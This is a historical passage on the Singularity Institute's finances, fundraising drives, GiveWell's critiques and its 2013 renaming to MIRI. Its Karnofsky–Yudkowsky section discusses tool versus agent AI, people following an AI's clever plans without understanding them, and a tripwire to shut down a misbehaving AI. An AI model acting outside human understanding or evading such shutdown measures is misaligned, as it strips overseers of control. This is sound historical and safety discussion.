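The 28-cent figure would have been misleading even if the salary had been real. It was Yudkowsky's share of the average dollar, but his salary was roughly constant from 2008 to 2010, so a new gift probably did not raise it. The reader who had calculated the figure then gave $10, partly to punish himself for his bias.

The filings also recorded the theft of $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts. The Institute accused a contractor with access to its accounts and pressed criminal charges. It discovered the theft in the same month it launched the Research Challenge. The appeal did not mention the theft, although Vassar told supporters about it in a separate email. The loss exceeded the public's donations to that drive, so those gifts in effect replaced part of the stolen money.

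Reinhart found that the Institute's savings would not last a year, and in *SIAI* he recommended building them up. This fits poorly with the high discount rate that Vassar had described, because a charity that values money now far more than money later should spend it. A reserve is still useful because it protects the staff if a large donor leaves, and the Institute told Karnofsky that it wanted cash available in case it met somebody it wanted to hire.

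### What a marginal $1,000 paid for

In late 2009 a LessWrong user asked the Institute why he should give $1,000 to it rather than to the SENS Foundation, which funded research on aging. He had so far given SENS about six times as much as he had given the Institute. He thought SENS was more likely to succeed first, which would help keep him alive until a friendly AI arrived. He could also see how more money would speed up laboratory work, but he saw less clearly how it would speed up the Institute's work.

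Salamon answered that the Institute was "strongly money-limited" and had a backlog of papers that needed authors. She said another $1,000 would pay for nearly a month of a junior researcher's work. She put the return very roughly at eight lives "per dollar donated". She clearly meant a dollar given to the Institute, so Kruel's later version of her claim was fairer than her defenders said.

| Basis | What $1,000 would buy |
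|---|---|
| Salamon's answer | Nearly a month of a junior researcher's time |
| Research Challenge budget | About 12 days of a skilled researcher's time, or a sixth of a conference paper |
| Future of Humanity Institute, at $200,000 for two years | Under 4 days of a postdoctoral researcher's time |
| The Institute's running costs in early 2011 | About 17 hours of the whole organization |

The Institute's researchers were cheap by these figures, but their work was worth funding only if it produced something. The fate of the Research Challenge papers suggests that the Institute lacked capable authors more than it lacked money. Its staff told Karnofsky in early 2011 that it had no immediate plans for more funding, so a gift of $1,000 at that point may mostly have added to its savings.

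The summer appeal listed plans for a Summit, several papers, a new website, a document on open research problems, more outside research associates, new sources of funding, and a document arguing that reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) is optimal philanthropy. All six plans in the winter appeal had been on the summer list. The plan for the philanthropy document was older still, since the outside author had failed to deliver a paper on the same subject. The Institute had thus spent a year inviting people interested in optimal philanthropy to donate without finishing its argument that they should.

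One reader asked what his money would change for each item on the winter list. He wrote that the Summit generally broke even, so it would happen without him, and that the website was probably important but hardly inspiring. Only the document on open problems seemed to him a good reason to give. Another reader pointed out that dozens of people on LessWrong could build a website as volunteers. The Institute replied that a professional designer had already made good progress on the new site, but that it had other design work for anyone willing.

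Some supporters also disagreed with Yudkowsky about which work deserved the money. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, which they wrote in June 2011, proposed paying for papers that would persuade AI researchers to take safety seriously. It called this work "very far from the realm of diminishing returns". Yudkowsky objected that a worried researcher still wouldn't know how to build a safe AI, and that if that researcher gave up, the next would build a dangerous one. Academic persuasion, he wrote, could only "buy time, and not very much of that". He wanted a team to solve the basic theory and then build a Friendly AI. The Institute's strategic plan of August 2011 included two more full-time researchers, but the winter appeal left them out.

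## Objections to the Institute's credibility, 2010 to 2012

While the Institute's supporters argued over which of its projects to fund, Karnofsky questioned whether donors should fund any of them. He first wrote about the Institute on the GiveWell blog in June 2010, when he announced that he would attend that summer's Summit. He then knew the subject only from two blogs and from talking to Vassar. He already believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of them, but he did not see the Institute as a strong opportunity for a donor. Over the next two years he explained why at increasing length, but little of his explanation concerned when AI would arrive.

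### Claims that put people off

Jonah Sinick, a graduate student in pure mathematics, thought the Institute was driving away the people it most needed. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, posted on LessWrong in August 2010, he argued that an unbelievable claim makes listeners think less of everything else the speaker stands for. His main example came from Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and a colleague would watch for another Yudkowsky, but "at present I don't know of any other person who could do that".

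Most of the clever people Sinick had met who knew of Yudkowsky did not find him credible, and Sinick believed this had made them less willing to think about AI risk. He concluded that donating to the Institute probably increased that risk. Carl Shulman, who worked at the Institute, thought its overall effect on opinion was positive. Sinick answered that even if Shulman was right, donors would do better to withhold their money and promise to give it once the staff were more careful.

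Sinick's evidence was his impression of his acquaintances. A reader who replied to him cited himself as another example. He was open to unpopular ideas, and LessWrong had convinced him to take the risks of new technology much more seriously, but he kept noticing things that looked like signs of a crank. A second reader had lowered his estimate of the Institute's chance of success after a row that drove a user named Roko off the site. Both readers still read LessWrong, so the discussion could not show how many people had left for good.

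Sinick also wrote to Vassar. He took the reply to mean that Vassar thought anyone put off by such remarks was too irrational to be worth recruiting, but admitted that he might have misunderstood. If he understood correctly, the policy was risky for a charity that needed mathematicians, since a good mathematician may also judge strangers by their manner.

Other users defended plain speaking. One asked what Yudkowsky, who was seeking donations, should say if somebody wanted to know whether his work was worth more than everyone else's. Another wrote that people can't choose how confident they are, and that changing how confident they seem amounts to lying. Sinick replied that organizations often give certain information only when asked, and that the staff should not make such claims without abundant evidence. He also thought the claim was false.

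The charge of lying would apply if a man who believes his work is the most important in the world told donors that it isn't, but not if he avoided the subject. The Institute's 2010 summary had already avoided the subject of dates in the same way.

One critic wanted to see the calculation that should persuade people to give the Institute most of their money. A user supplied one with assumed figures: a 1 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a century, and spending of $10 million a year that would cut this risk by a tenth. The user calculated a cost of $1,000 per life saved, about the same as the best ordinary charities. The correct result from those inputs is about $140, which is still more than a thousand times the cost implied by Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar.

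Sinick soon decided his own public relations had been poor. In October he wrote *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, which called his series of posts a failure in one sense. In 2014 he added a note saying his picture of the Institute had been somewhat unrepresentative. He still considered the concerns legitimate.

### Confusion with Kurzweil

Another complaint was that academics often confused the Institute with Kurzweil's ventures. A LessWrong user reported that academics saw Singularity University, a training program Kurzweil had co-founded, as some sort of scam because it charged $25,000 for two months. They also thought his ideas about exponential change were naive, and assumed that the Singularity Institute was behind all of it. A supporter was embarrassed to mention the Institute's full name because many people took the word "Singularity" as a sign that the speaker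 was crazy.

Users suggested calling the Institute a philosophy institute or an AI think tank. One proposed a body that would study the dangers of all kinds of AI, including job losses and hacked robots, so that scientists who trusted its work on ordinary machines might listen to it about superintelligence. Another doubted that a new image would help much, because the same academics would have called the idea of Friendly AI crazy fifteen years earlier, whoever had proposed it.

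That may be true of the idea, but the Institute had helped cause the confusion with Kurzweil. Dates harmed its reputation most through this confusion, because it gave academics who rejected his forecasts a reason to dismiss the Institute as well.

### An important cause and a doubtful charity

In August 2010 Paul Crowley, a reader of the GiveWell blog, asked how a charity that helps people alive today could compete with one that reduces the risk of extinction even slightly. The question assumes that the second charity succeeds. Karnofsky agreed with the point as stated, but saw an "enormous gulf" between it and the conclusion that people should support charities working to reduce extinction risk.

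It also bothered him that the arguments for such charities seemed equally strong whatever the facts about the present day, the project or its staff. An argument based only on the value of the human race, for example, would have been just as strong in 1910. A well-supported forecast of AI's arrival would have answered part of this complaint by tying the appeal to a particular period, but the Institute had none.

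The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended acting on small probabilities. In some American states, a single vote has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be sensible. By the same reasoning, he thought it could be worth paying for a one in 10 million chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point. On average, that cuts the risk by one in a billion, which he believed a lifetime of effective donations could achieve. With 7 billion people alive, this would save an average of seven lives. That is a poor return on a lifetime of giving if other charities can save a life for $1,000, so the argument works only for donors who also count future generations.

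Karnofsky replied that he would pay to prevent a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but that he could not comfortably put the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low. He compared donating in this situation to falling for "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to harm an enormous number of people unless he is given five dollars. The stranger can make paying look worthwhile, however unlikely the threat is, by naming a large enough number of victims.

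### The interview of February 2011

When Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011, they put its costs at about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans for more funding, so he did not need to decide whether to recommend it to new donors. He wanted to know whether to tell existing donors to keep giving or to stop, which he described in stock-market terms as "hold" or "sell".

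The staff did mention one idea that needed money, Vassar's plan for a "Persistent Problems Group" of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition. The group might not have been part of the Institute, and funding it would have been a strange use of money donated to make AI safe.

Karnofsky's doubts were about the team. Many impressive people spoke at the Summits, but few explicitly endorsed the Institute's mission or its ability to carry it out. The staff named Thiel and Tallinn, who had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking, without success, for somebody with a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas. Karnofsky said talking to Tallinn might help change his mind. He also wanted to see patents, publications or successful products, because people with rare insight into AI should be able to produce something outsiders can recognize.

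The Institute's staff thought that publishing techniques useful for building AI could help somebody else build a dangerous one first. Karnofsky suggested that they work in seemingly harmless areas such as speech recognition and translation. Translation turned out to be less harmless than it looked, because in 2017 Google researchers working on it designed the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. The staff's caution was therefore reasonable, but it meant that donors could not tell whether the team was hiding its discoveries or had made none.

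In January 2012 Karnofsky told a reader of the GiveWell blog that the Institute's representatives had since implied it could use more money, but had shown no interest in explaining this to him in detail. They had published a list of uses for an extra $500,000 a year the previous August, so he evidently wanted more detail than the list gave.

### Why a huge estimate may count for little

Karnofsky explained his general objection to such calculations in August 2011, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He criticized people who multiply several rough guesses together and rank charities by the result. Some of them had told him that "any imaginable probability of success" made charities working to prevent extinction the best ones.

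He started with restaurant reviews. A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably no better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate corrects for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

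Nobody can count reviews for a charity's expected value, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. The donor begins with a prior, which is a belief about how much good such actions usually do, with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Somebody then presents an estimate *x*, whose error has standard deviation *e*. If the prior and the error both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, the donor should conclude:

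adjusted value = (*m* ÷ *s*² + *x* ÷ *e*²) ÷ (1 ÷ *s*² + 1 ÷ *e*²)

This averages the prior and the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. Dario Amodei, a physicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell. In the table the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is always 10.

| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
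|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

In the last row, the calculation is (0 + 10 ÷ 100) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 100), or about 0.1. The estimate is ten standard deviations above the prior, but it is so unreliable that it barely changes the donor's belief.

The same formula works on a logarithmic scale, which suits charities whose effectiveness differs by factors of ten. Suppose a donor's prior is one life saved per $1,000, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and she thinks the error in Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar has a standard deviation of a factor of 1,000. In powers of ten, the prior is −3 and the estimate is 0.9, so the result is (−3 + 0.9 ÷ 9) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 9) = −2.61, or about one life per $400. Her central guess is now about 2.5 times better than her prior, although Salamon's estimate was 8,000 times better. If she thought the estimate's error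 had a standard deviation of only a factor of ten, the result would be about one life per $11.

Karnofsky also showed that, with his original prior, an estimate of *X* with an error as large as the estimate has an adjusted value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). When *X* is above 1, a bigger claim therefore has a lower adjusted value. For a claim of one million, the formula gives about one millionth. Assuming that the claim is 99.99 percent likely to be wrong, which many people consider careful, gives 0.0001 × *X*, or 100.

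This last result depends heavily on the model. On the logarithmic scale, if the error stays the same, a bolder claim still raises the donor's estimate a little. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the charity Giving What We Can, accepted the principle of adjusting estimates but objected that normal and lognormal curves are wrong for cases like the mugging. Under a normal curve, an effect far above the average is almost impossible, so anyone who chooses that curve has already rejected most of what the Institute was claiming.

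The choice of prior also matters a great deal. David Barry, another reader of the GiveWell post, considered a health program with a published cost of $100 per life saved and assumed this put it in the top 5 percent. He calculated a prior of $4,500 per life if the middle 95 percent of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, and $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. Karnofsky admitted that he couldn't say what the right prior was. He trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and said he would probably keep his objection even if the formula proved flawed.

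His argument gives donors a good reason to distrust a number like eight lives per dollar. But it can't show that a gift to the Institute was worth little, because that conclusion depends on a prior for unprecedented projects, and nobody had a record of such projects to base one on.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky agreed with much of this. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*, he wrote that he had told his colleagues "over and over" to stop using arguments from a small probability of a large impact. He thought that somebody who can't argue for a medium probability "shouldn't bother". The Institute's staff had likewise said in the February interview that others might invoke Pascal's Mugging on their behalf but that they did not.

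He objected to the charts, though. He wrote that when an estimate falls far outside what the prior allows, the donor should notice that she is confused instead of averaging the estimate with the prior. This criticism is fair for the first row of the table, where a precise measurement contradicts a confident belief. It doesn't apply to the last row, because an estimate with an error of 10 can easily be off by 10.

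Yudkowsky then called AI "a screaming emergency at this point in our civilization's development", though he gave no date for the emergency. He wrote that any sensible plan for the world's philanthropy would spend $10 million a year on Friendly AI, about ten times the Institute's total spending in 2011.

Yudkowsky's medium probability combined the claim that smarter-than-human AI would probably have an enormous impact with the claim that people could do something about it. Neither claim is an estimate of the Institute's chance of success, and a reader complained that Yudkowsky had never given one when asked. Another reader asked what people should do if they thought the chance was small. Yudkowsky suggested that they look for something more promising, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, and otherwise pick the most competent people working on the problem and gamble on them.

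He defended the gamble by asking readers to imagine the world's financial sector running on $600,000 a year. Nobody would think it worth expanding, he said, because they would never have seen what it could do with more money. A reader replied that able people were scarcer than money, and that a very capable team would probably attract a rich backer anyway. In that case, a small donor's gift would achieve little even if the team succeeded.

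### The objections to Friendly AI

Karnofsky published his full assessment, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, on LessWrong in May 2012. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and said that he would probably try to raise money for the Institute if it changed his mind. His objections to its plan for AI rest on five premises:

1. A small mistake in the goals of an all-powerful AI could be fatal, as the Institute itself argued.
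2. People rarely get a complicated plan right without testing it first.
3. An AI that acts on its own, which he called an agent, is more dangerous than a tool, which works out an answer and shows it to a person.
4. Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, and advanced AI probably can too.
5. AI will probably develop in ways that make early theories of Friendliness irrelevant.

He concluded that the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make extinction more likely.

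Based on the first two premises, Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 percent, even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the proof that an AI was Friendly. In July, Muehlhauser answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the Institute had always said the problem was very hard, and that not trying would be worse. This answer works only if the alternative is an agent that nobody has tried to make safe, so it depends on whether Karnofsky was right about tools.

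Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can ignore it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought an advanced tool could help researchers solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make the Institute's earlier work unnecessary.

Yudkowsky replied in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that both kinds of AI need experts who can look at a mathematical design and see what it would do in the real world. Even a planning program, for example, has to identify the human user within its own model of the world, and it can get this wrong. He did not completely deny that tools might be safer.

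Two readers of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* added practical arguments. One pointed out that people might follow an AI's long and clever plan without understanding it, and so act on its behalf. The other, a system administrator, said that whenever a program of his gave reliable answers, he let it act on them with as little human input as possible. Muehlhauser similarly argued that if six teams build only tools, a seventh can still build an agent and destroy the world.

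Karnofsky had anticipated this. He wrote that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would not slow down to use a theory of Friendliness either, so the world would need security measures instead. Muehlhauser's reply doesn't really address that point. The readers' arguments are stronger because even careful people could turn their tools into agents just for convenience.

For the fifth premise, Karnofsky compared some of the Institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky had misunderstood the plan. The Institute wanted a team of experts who could judge which research would stay useful, and it was not committed to a single theory. This flexibility made the plan harder to refute, but also harder for a donor to evaluate. Muehlhauser's account also differs from what the staff told Karnofsky in 2011, when they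 described their work as groundwork for building a Friendly AI.

### The objections to donating

Karnofsky's case against giving to the Institute would stand even if he was wrong about tools. It has five premises as well:

1. When a charity attempts something new, donors have to judge it mainly by the ability of its people.
2. The Institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements, and had passed up chances to test itself.
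3. It had made serious mistakes and spent most of its time on things other than AI.
4. A group does not deserve money just because nobody else is working on the problem.
5. Withholding money would encourage the Institute to improve, and donors could save it for something better.

The fourth premise challenges the Institute's appeals most directly. Karnofsky did not dispute that few people worked on AI risk, but he suggested that donors put their money in a fund reserved for threats to human survival and wait. Muehlhauser replied that the charity running such a fund would not have to follow donors' wishes, and that improving the Institute would be easier than starting a new group. He also named his own organization and the Future of Humanity Institute as the two working most directly on AI risk. Less than a year earlier, the Singularity Institute had called itself the only organization dedicated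 to the problem.

Karnofsky looked for public statements in which Thiel or Kurzweil agreed with the Institute's specific views and found none. After hearing both men speak at Summits, he thought they disagreed with the Institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits his 2009 remark that a delayed Singularity might be the most dangerous scenario. Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it had not tried very hard to get them.

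Muehlhauser also agreed that the Institute's arguments were often vague, that its staff had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organization. Karnofsky was also troubled by a 2009 theft equal to 22 percent of that year's budget. Muehlhauser blamed two former employees and said that courts had ordered them to repay all of it, but the Institute had so far recovered only several thousand dollars.

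Yudkowsky, a member of the staff, wrote in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute's recent improvements could not have happened without more funding. Muehlhauser, also on the staff, publicly disagreed. He said that keeping a list of donors, tracking expenses and writing a strategic plan were all in a beginner's book, *Nonprofits for Dummies*, and that many of these things cost little. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky then explained that he had known he could not run the organization himself, and that donations had kept it going until it found somebody who could.

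Muehlhauser's account weakens some of the earlier appeals. In late 2009 Salamon had told a donor that the Institute was "strongly money-limited", but if Muehlhauser was right, poor management was also holding it back, and more money would not have fixed that. Yudkowsky's version makes the donations look more worthwhile, since it means they kept the Institute running until it had a competent manager. Donors could not have known this would happen, and the Institute might just as easily have continued without one.

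One reader concluded that if the staff had ignored basic advice about running a charity, they might also have ignored basic knowledge when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another had seen several small charities take years to discover the same obvious practices, and thought the Institute was quite normal. Its bad bookkeeping is therefore weak evidence about its ideas on AI, but much better evidence about what it would do with a donation. Karnofsky was largely right about the latter, as Muehlhauser admitted.

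Muehlhauser also repeated that the Institute did not rely on tiny probabilities and argued that the chance of a large impact was "not tiny". That estimate, like Yudkowsky's medium probability, applies to the effort as a whole. One donor's share is tiny in any case, and Karnofsky had said in 2010 that he would accept a tiny probability if he could trust it. He was asking for evidence about the Institute, which its general position on probabilities did not provide.

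### How little of the dispute was about dates

Karnofsky raised the timing of AI only in passing, as one of several lesser objections. He summarized the Institute's position as "some chance" of vastly superhuman AI within 20 to 100 years and did not challenge that range, but he wrote that it wasn't clear whether AI was "imminent enough to be relevant" or whether other dangers were closer. If the lesser objections had been the only ones, he would have found the Institute's case strong.

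Timing matters indirectly to Karnofsky's Facebook comparison. The longer AI takes to arrive, the more the world changes beforehand, and the more likely early theories are to be useless. When Tallinn and Karnofsky (2011) discussed possible safety tools, such as a hidden tripwire that would shut down a misbehaving AI, Tallinn said their value was hard to assess because of the "unknown gap" before anyone would need them. "That's exactly my issue though," Karnofsky answered. A reliable forecast of AI by 2020 would have weakened this objection, and one of AI in 2100 would have made it much stronger.

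Few people in these disputes asked for a forecast. One LessWrong user, commenting on *Other Existential Risks* in 2010, hoped for more discussion of when general AI might arrive. But the user's own first point was that so few people were working on hostile AI that the next dollar might be best spent there, even if other dangers were greater.

In his reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser briefly argued for starting work now. He said that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, and that research can improve the odds. He gave four reasons not to wait: the research might take a long time, the market would not pay for enough of it, the change could come very quickly, and AI "may not be that far away". Only the last concerned when AI would arrive, and it was too vague to commit him to much.

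Muehlhauser himself asked why anyone should think AI is coming anytime soon. He called the question too complicated to discuss there and referred readers to his chapter with Salamon and to The Uncertain Future, neither of which committed the Institute to a date.

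## The last Summits, the 2012 drives and the change of name

When Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the timing of AI was too complicated to discuss, the Institute was selling tickets to the Summit, whose star speaker, Kurzweil, had given the same dates for AI for years. Kurzweil spoke at all three of the remaining Summits, in San Francisco in 2010, New York in 2011 and San Francisco in 2012. Two months after the last one, the Institute sold both the conference and its own name.

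### Less AI on the program

By 2010 the Summit was turning into a general science conference. That year the magician James Randi asked whether there was such a thing as scientific consensus, and Irene Pepperberg, known for her work with parrots, discussed nonhuman intelligence. The 2011 program included a history of Bayes' theorem and a talk on regenerative medicine. In 2012 Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence, Carl Zimmer on viruses, and Temple Grandin on how different people think. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman answered questions that year.

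Few talks were about making AI safe. Judging by the titles in MIRI's list, one of 21 entries covered the subject in 2010, one of 24 in 2011 and one of 17 in 2012, compared with at least three of 25 in 2007. These counts are rough, since speakers could raise the subject in talks about something else. Even the Institute's leaders sometimes chose other topics. In 2010 Yudkowsky spoke on "Simplified humanism and positive futurism" and Vassar on "The Darwinian method". Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, also spoke that year, and contacts they made around the event later proved important.

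The Summit's audience was not growing. More than 800 people came in 2009 and more than 600 in 2010. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) gives a figure of over 600 for the Summit that October, when an early two-day ticket cost $635. Yet in December the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, announcing a talk by visitors from the Institute, described the Summit as attracting "about 1,000 attendees".

### What the speakers said about dates

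*Revenge of the nerds*, a report in The Independent on the 2010 Summit, said that Kurzweil expected the outcome to be clear by 2045, for better or worse. The reporter thought this "sense of imminence and immediacy" made people argue so passionately about the Singularity and drew rich investors to it.

The 2011 Summit gave more room to doubts about progress. Vassar debated the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that innovation had slowed since the 1970s. But the Summit also featured David Ferrucci, who had led the team behind IBM's Watson, and Ken Jennings, one of the champions Watson had beaten. A Russian entrepreneur presented a project called "Immortality 2045".

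Kurzweil opened his 2012 keynote with the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, and added, "No, it isn't here yet, but it's getting nearer," to laughter and applause, according to *Reporting on the 2012 Singularity Summit* (Fight Aging!, 2012). Three months later he gave O'Keefe a date for a working artificial brain: "I've consistently said 2029" (*Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, 2013).

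Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute spent much of his 2012 talk, *How We're Predicting AI*, arguing against forecasts like that one. He distinguished "grind" from "insight". A studio can estimate when its next blockbuster will be ready because finishing it is grind, which enough people can complete given enough time, but proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, takes insight, and nobody could predict when that would come. He said that forecasters who extend Moore's law until a computer matches the power of a human brain are predicting grind and have skipped the question of how the computer then becomes intelligent.

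A listener asked whether more uncertainty meant expecting AI later. Armstrong said the uncertainty went in both directions, and that his 80 percent range was "something like 5 to 100 years", which got a laugh. If he split the remaining 20 percent evenly, he was giving AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2017. Someone who was quite sure of Kurzweil's 2029 would have given such an early arrival a much lower chance. A wide range can therefore be a stronger reason to hurry than a confident date, though the audience may not have taken it that way.

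Vinge (2012), in *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, was also less definite than he had been in 2008, when he expected the Singularity by 2030. He now called it the most likely future for "the next few decades", barring disasters, and described the usual estimates of the brain's computing power and of future hardware as "highly dubious". He was also more optimistic than his hosts about what would come first. He thought there was a good chance that the first superhuman mind would be hundreds of millions of people working together over the Internet, and that this group could safely guide whatever followed, which gave a donor who believed him less reason to hurry.

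Tallinn, one of the Institute's largest donors, used the word "imminent" in the abstract of his 2012 talk, reprinted in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). The abstract describes how strange it seems to be born "just decades before an imminent technological singularity". He was setting up a puzzle about whether we live in a simulation rather than appealing for funds.

### The two drives of 2012

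| | Summer drive | Winter drive |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 31 July 2012 | 20 January 2013, extended from 5 January |
| Maximum match | $150,000 | $115,000 |
| Matching donors | 4 | 8 |
| Raised, with the match | $300,000 | $230,000 |
| Date or period given for AI | None | None |

The summer text, MIRI's *Summer Challenge* (2012), was largely a progress report. The Institute listed eleven things it had done since August 2011 and cited the section of its strategic plan where it had promised each one. They included a document on open research problems, drafts of several papers, a redesigned website, monthly progress reports and a public page with its tax filings. The Institute had also obtained free advertising from Google worth $40,000 a month. Its plans included another Summit, more research on AI risk and a series of articles by Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI.

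Some donors had been asking for this kind of detail. Brandon Reinhart, one of the four matching donors, had gone through the Institute's tax filings a year earlier to decide whether it deserved his money. The drive reached its goal two days early. In MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute was "a bit behind where I hoped we'd be by now". He blamed the effort it had put into the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a new charity that taught people to reason better.

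The Institute's publicity still conveyed some urgency about when AI would arrive, but as with Tallinn in 2010, it came from a donor rather than the staff. That newsletter also carried an interview with Robin Powell, who had given $200 a month since August 2004. He told readers that "AI is coming, relatively soon" and that "now is the time to spend time and money".

In its winter appeal, also posted on LessWrong as *2012 Winter Fundraiser for the Singularity Institute*, the Institute announced "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" after twelve years spent largely on building a movement. It planned to spend "a much larger share of the funds we raise" on research in 2013. It reported eleven new research publications in 2012 and a week-long mathematics workshop in November, whose four participants thought their result was worth one to three papers.

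The 2012 appeals dropped all the earlier language about AI's arrival. In 2007 the Institute had placed powerful AI "in the coming decades" and called it urgent. It had printed Tallinn's "this century" and "only one shot" in 2010, and had pointed to Watson in 2011. In 2012 it stressed only the urgency of the match, repeating the familiar "Now is your chance" and, in both texts, offering "a better than usual chance to move our work forward". The winter deadline then moved by 15 days. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) announced that the drive had reached its goal on the new last day.

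In the comments under the winter appeal, a reader who had saved money for the drive mentioned a rumor that CFAR needed it more. Yudkowsky answered that a dollar probably did more good at CFAR at the time, because CFAR was new and had very little funding. But the Institute was already supporting CFAR and would probably lend it more, so the choice mattered less than it seemed, and flipping a coin was "pretty close to my own current stance". Muehlhauser advised giving to whichever was more exciting. When another reader asked whether he really believed that, he said this advice would raise the most money from people who give by emotion, and that people who give by calculation would do their sums anyway.

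This was honest but awkward for the appeal above it, which asked for money to move the Institute into research. The Institute's best-known researcher leaned slightly toward spending the next dollar on teaching people to think, because he knew of no good way to find either researchers or funding without such people.

One donor in the thread gave $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year, and another check was for $20,000. If both $20,000 gifts counted toward the match, they made up more than a third of what the public gave.

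### Selling the Summit and the name

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute had moved its website to that address only in June, according to Timelines. Neither side named a price in its announcement. The Institute would help to produce some later Summits, and most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for hiring a team to work on Friendly AI.

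Muehlhauser said in the press release that the Summit was being sold because the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000 and because the sale would help pay for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. He said changing the name would also end the confusion between the two organizations. He credited Vassar with making the Summit valuable enough to sell, and called the deal the nonprofit equivalent of "a successful exit".

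Some reporters called Kurzweil the Institute's director, but he may not have known that he had any position there. In the comments on Joshua Fox's *The Singularity Wars* (2013), Muehlhauser wrote that he had looked through the minutes of old board meetings. As far as he could tell, Kurzweil had not known he was on the board for most of the time he was nominally a member, because of a misunderstanding with Emerson.

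The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013, and its web address became intelligence.org. MIRI (2013) explained that, in its market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. It chose a general name, like those of university departments, which also suited its move toward technical work.

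Most supporters who commented were pleased with the change. In the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one said that "Singularity" sounded pseudoscientific, and another said that people in the pub who had heard the word answered "ah, Kurzweil!" Someone joked that a more accurate version of the old name would have left open whether the Institute was for or against AI. A few were sorry to lose the old name, and one pointed out that the same people were still doing the same things.

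Fox, one of the Institute's research associates, liked the new name because it dropped two terms that put people off, "Singularity" and "Artificial Intelligence". Software companies had avoided the term "Artificial Intelligence" since the field's collapse in the early 1990s. He admitted that the new name would also suit any laboratory trying to build machine intelligence as fast as possible. He was even happier that the Summit was gone, because he thought it had "always" been off-topic. A reader agreed that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't share the Institute's views, and expected to donate more now that the Institute had stopped doing so.

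### The strategy of April 2013

In April, MIRI (2013) said it would put much less effort into public outreach. It was not clear to MIRI that more outreach had high marginal value, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a new center at Cambridge had prestige that MIRI could not match. The Cambridge center was not a reliable substitute, however, because Muehlhauser had written two months earlier that it still had no funding.

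MIRI planned to put most of its research effort into the mathematics of Friendly AI, such as how a program that rewrites itself could trust its successor. Its main arguments were that good strategy research is hard to buy and that mathematicians will work on a clearly stated problem whether or not they think it matters to the world. Strategy work, it said, rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share, including "AI timelines agnosticism". MIRI reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, had commented on a draft of one of its results within hours.

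The plan also offered donors a cheap way to fund research, since MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each. If the first cost the same and was worth one to three papers, each paper cost about $1,700 to $5,000, compared with $5,960 in the budget the Institute had shown donors in 2009. But the estimate of one to three papers came from the participants themselves, and the $5,000 presumably left out staff salaries.

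In December the Institute had said that qualified people were available "if we can afford to hire them". In April it wrote that it might hire new mathematicians "but we might not", because small workshops were a cheaper way to learn how to produce results, though it did describe itself as "somewhat funding limited". The change might have surprised anyone who had given in the winter to help hire researchers. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) continued in the same direction, leaving most outreach to other groups.

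### Why the appeals grew calmer

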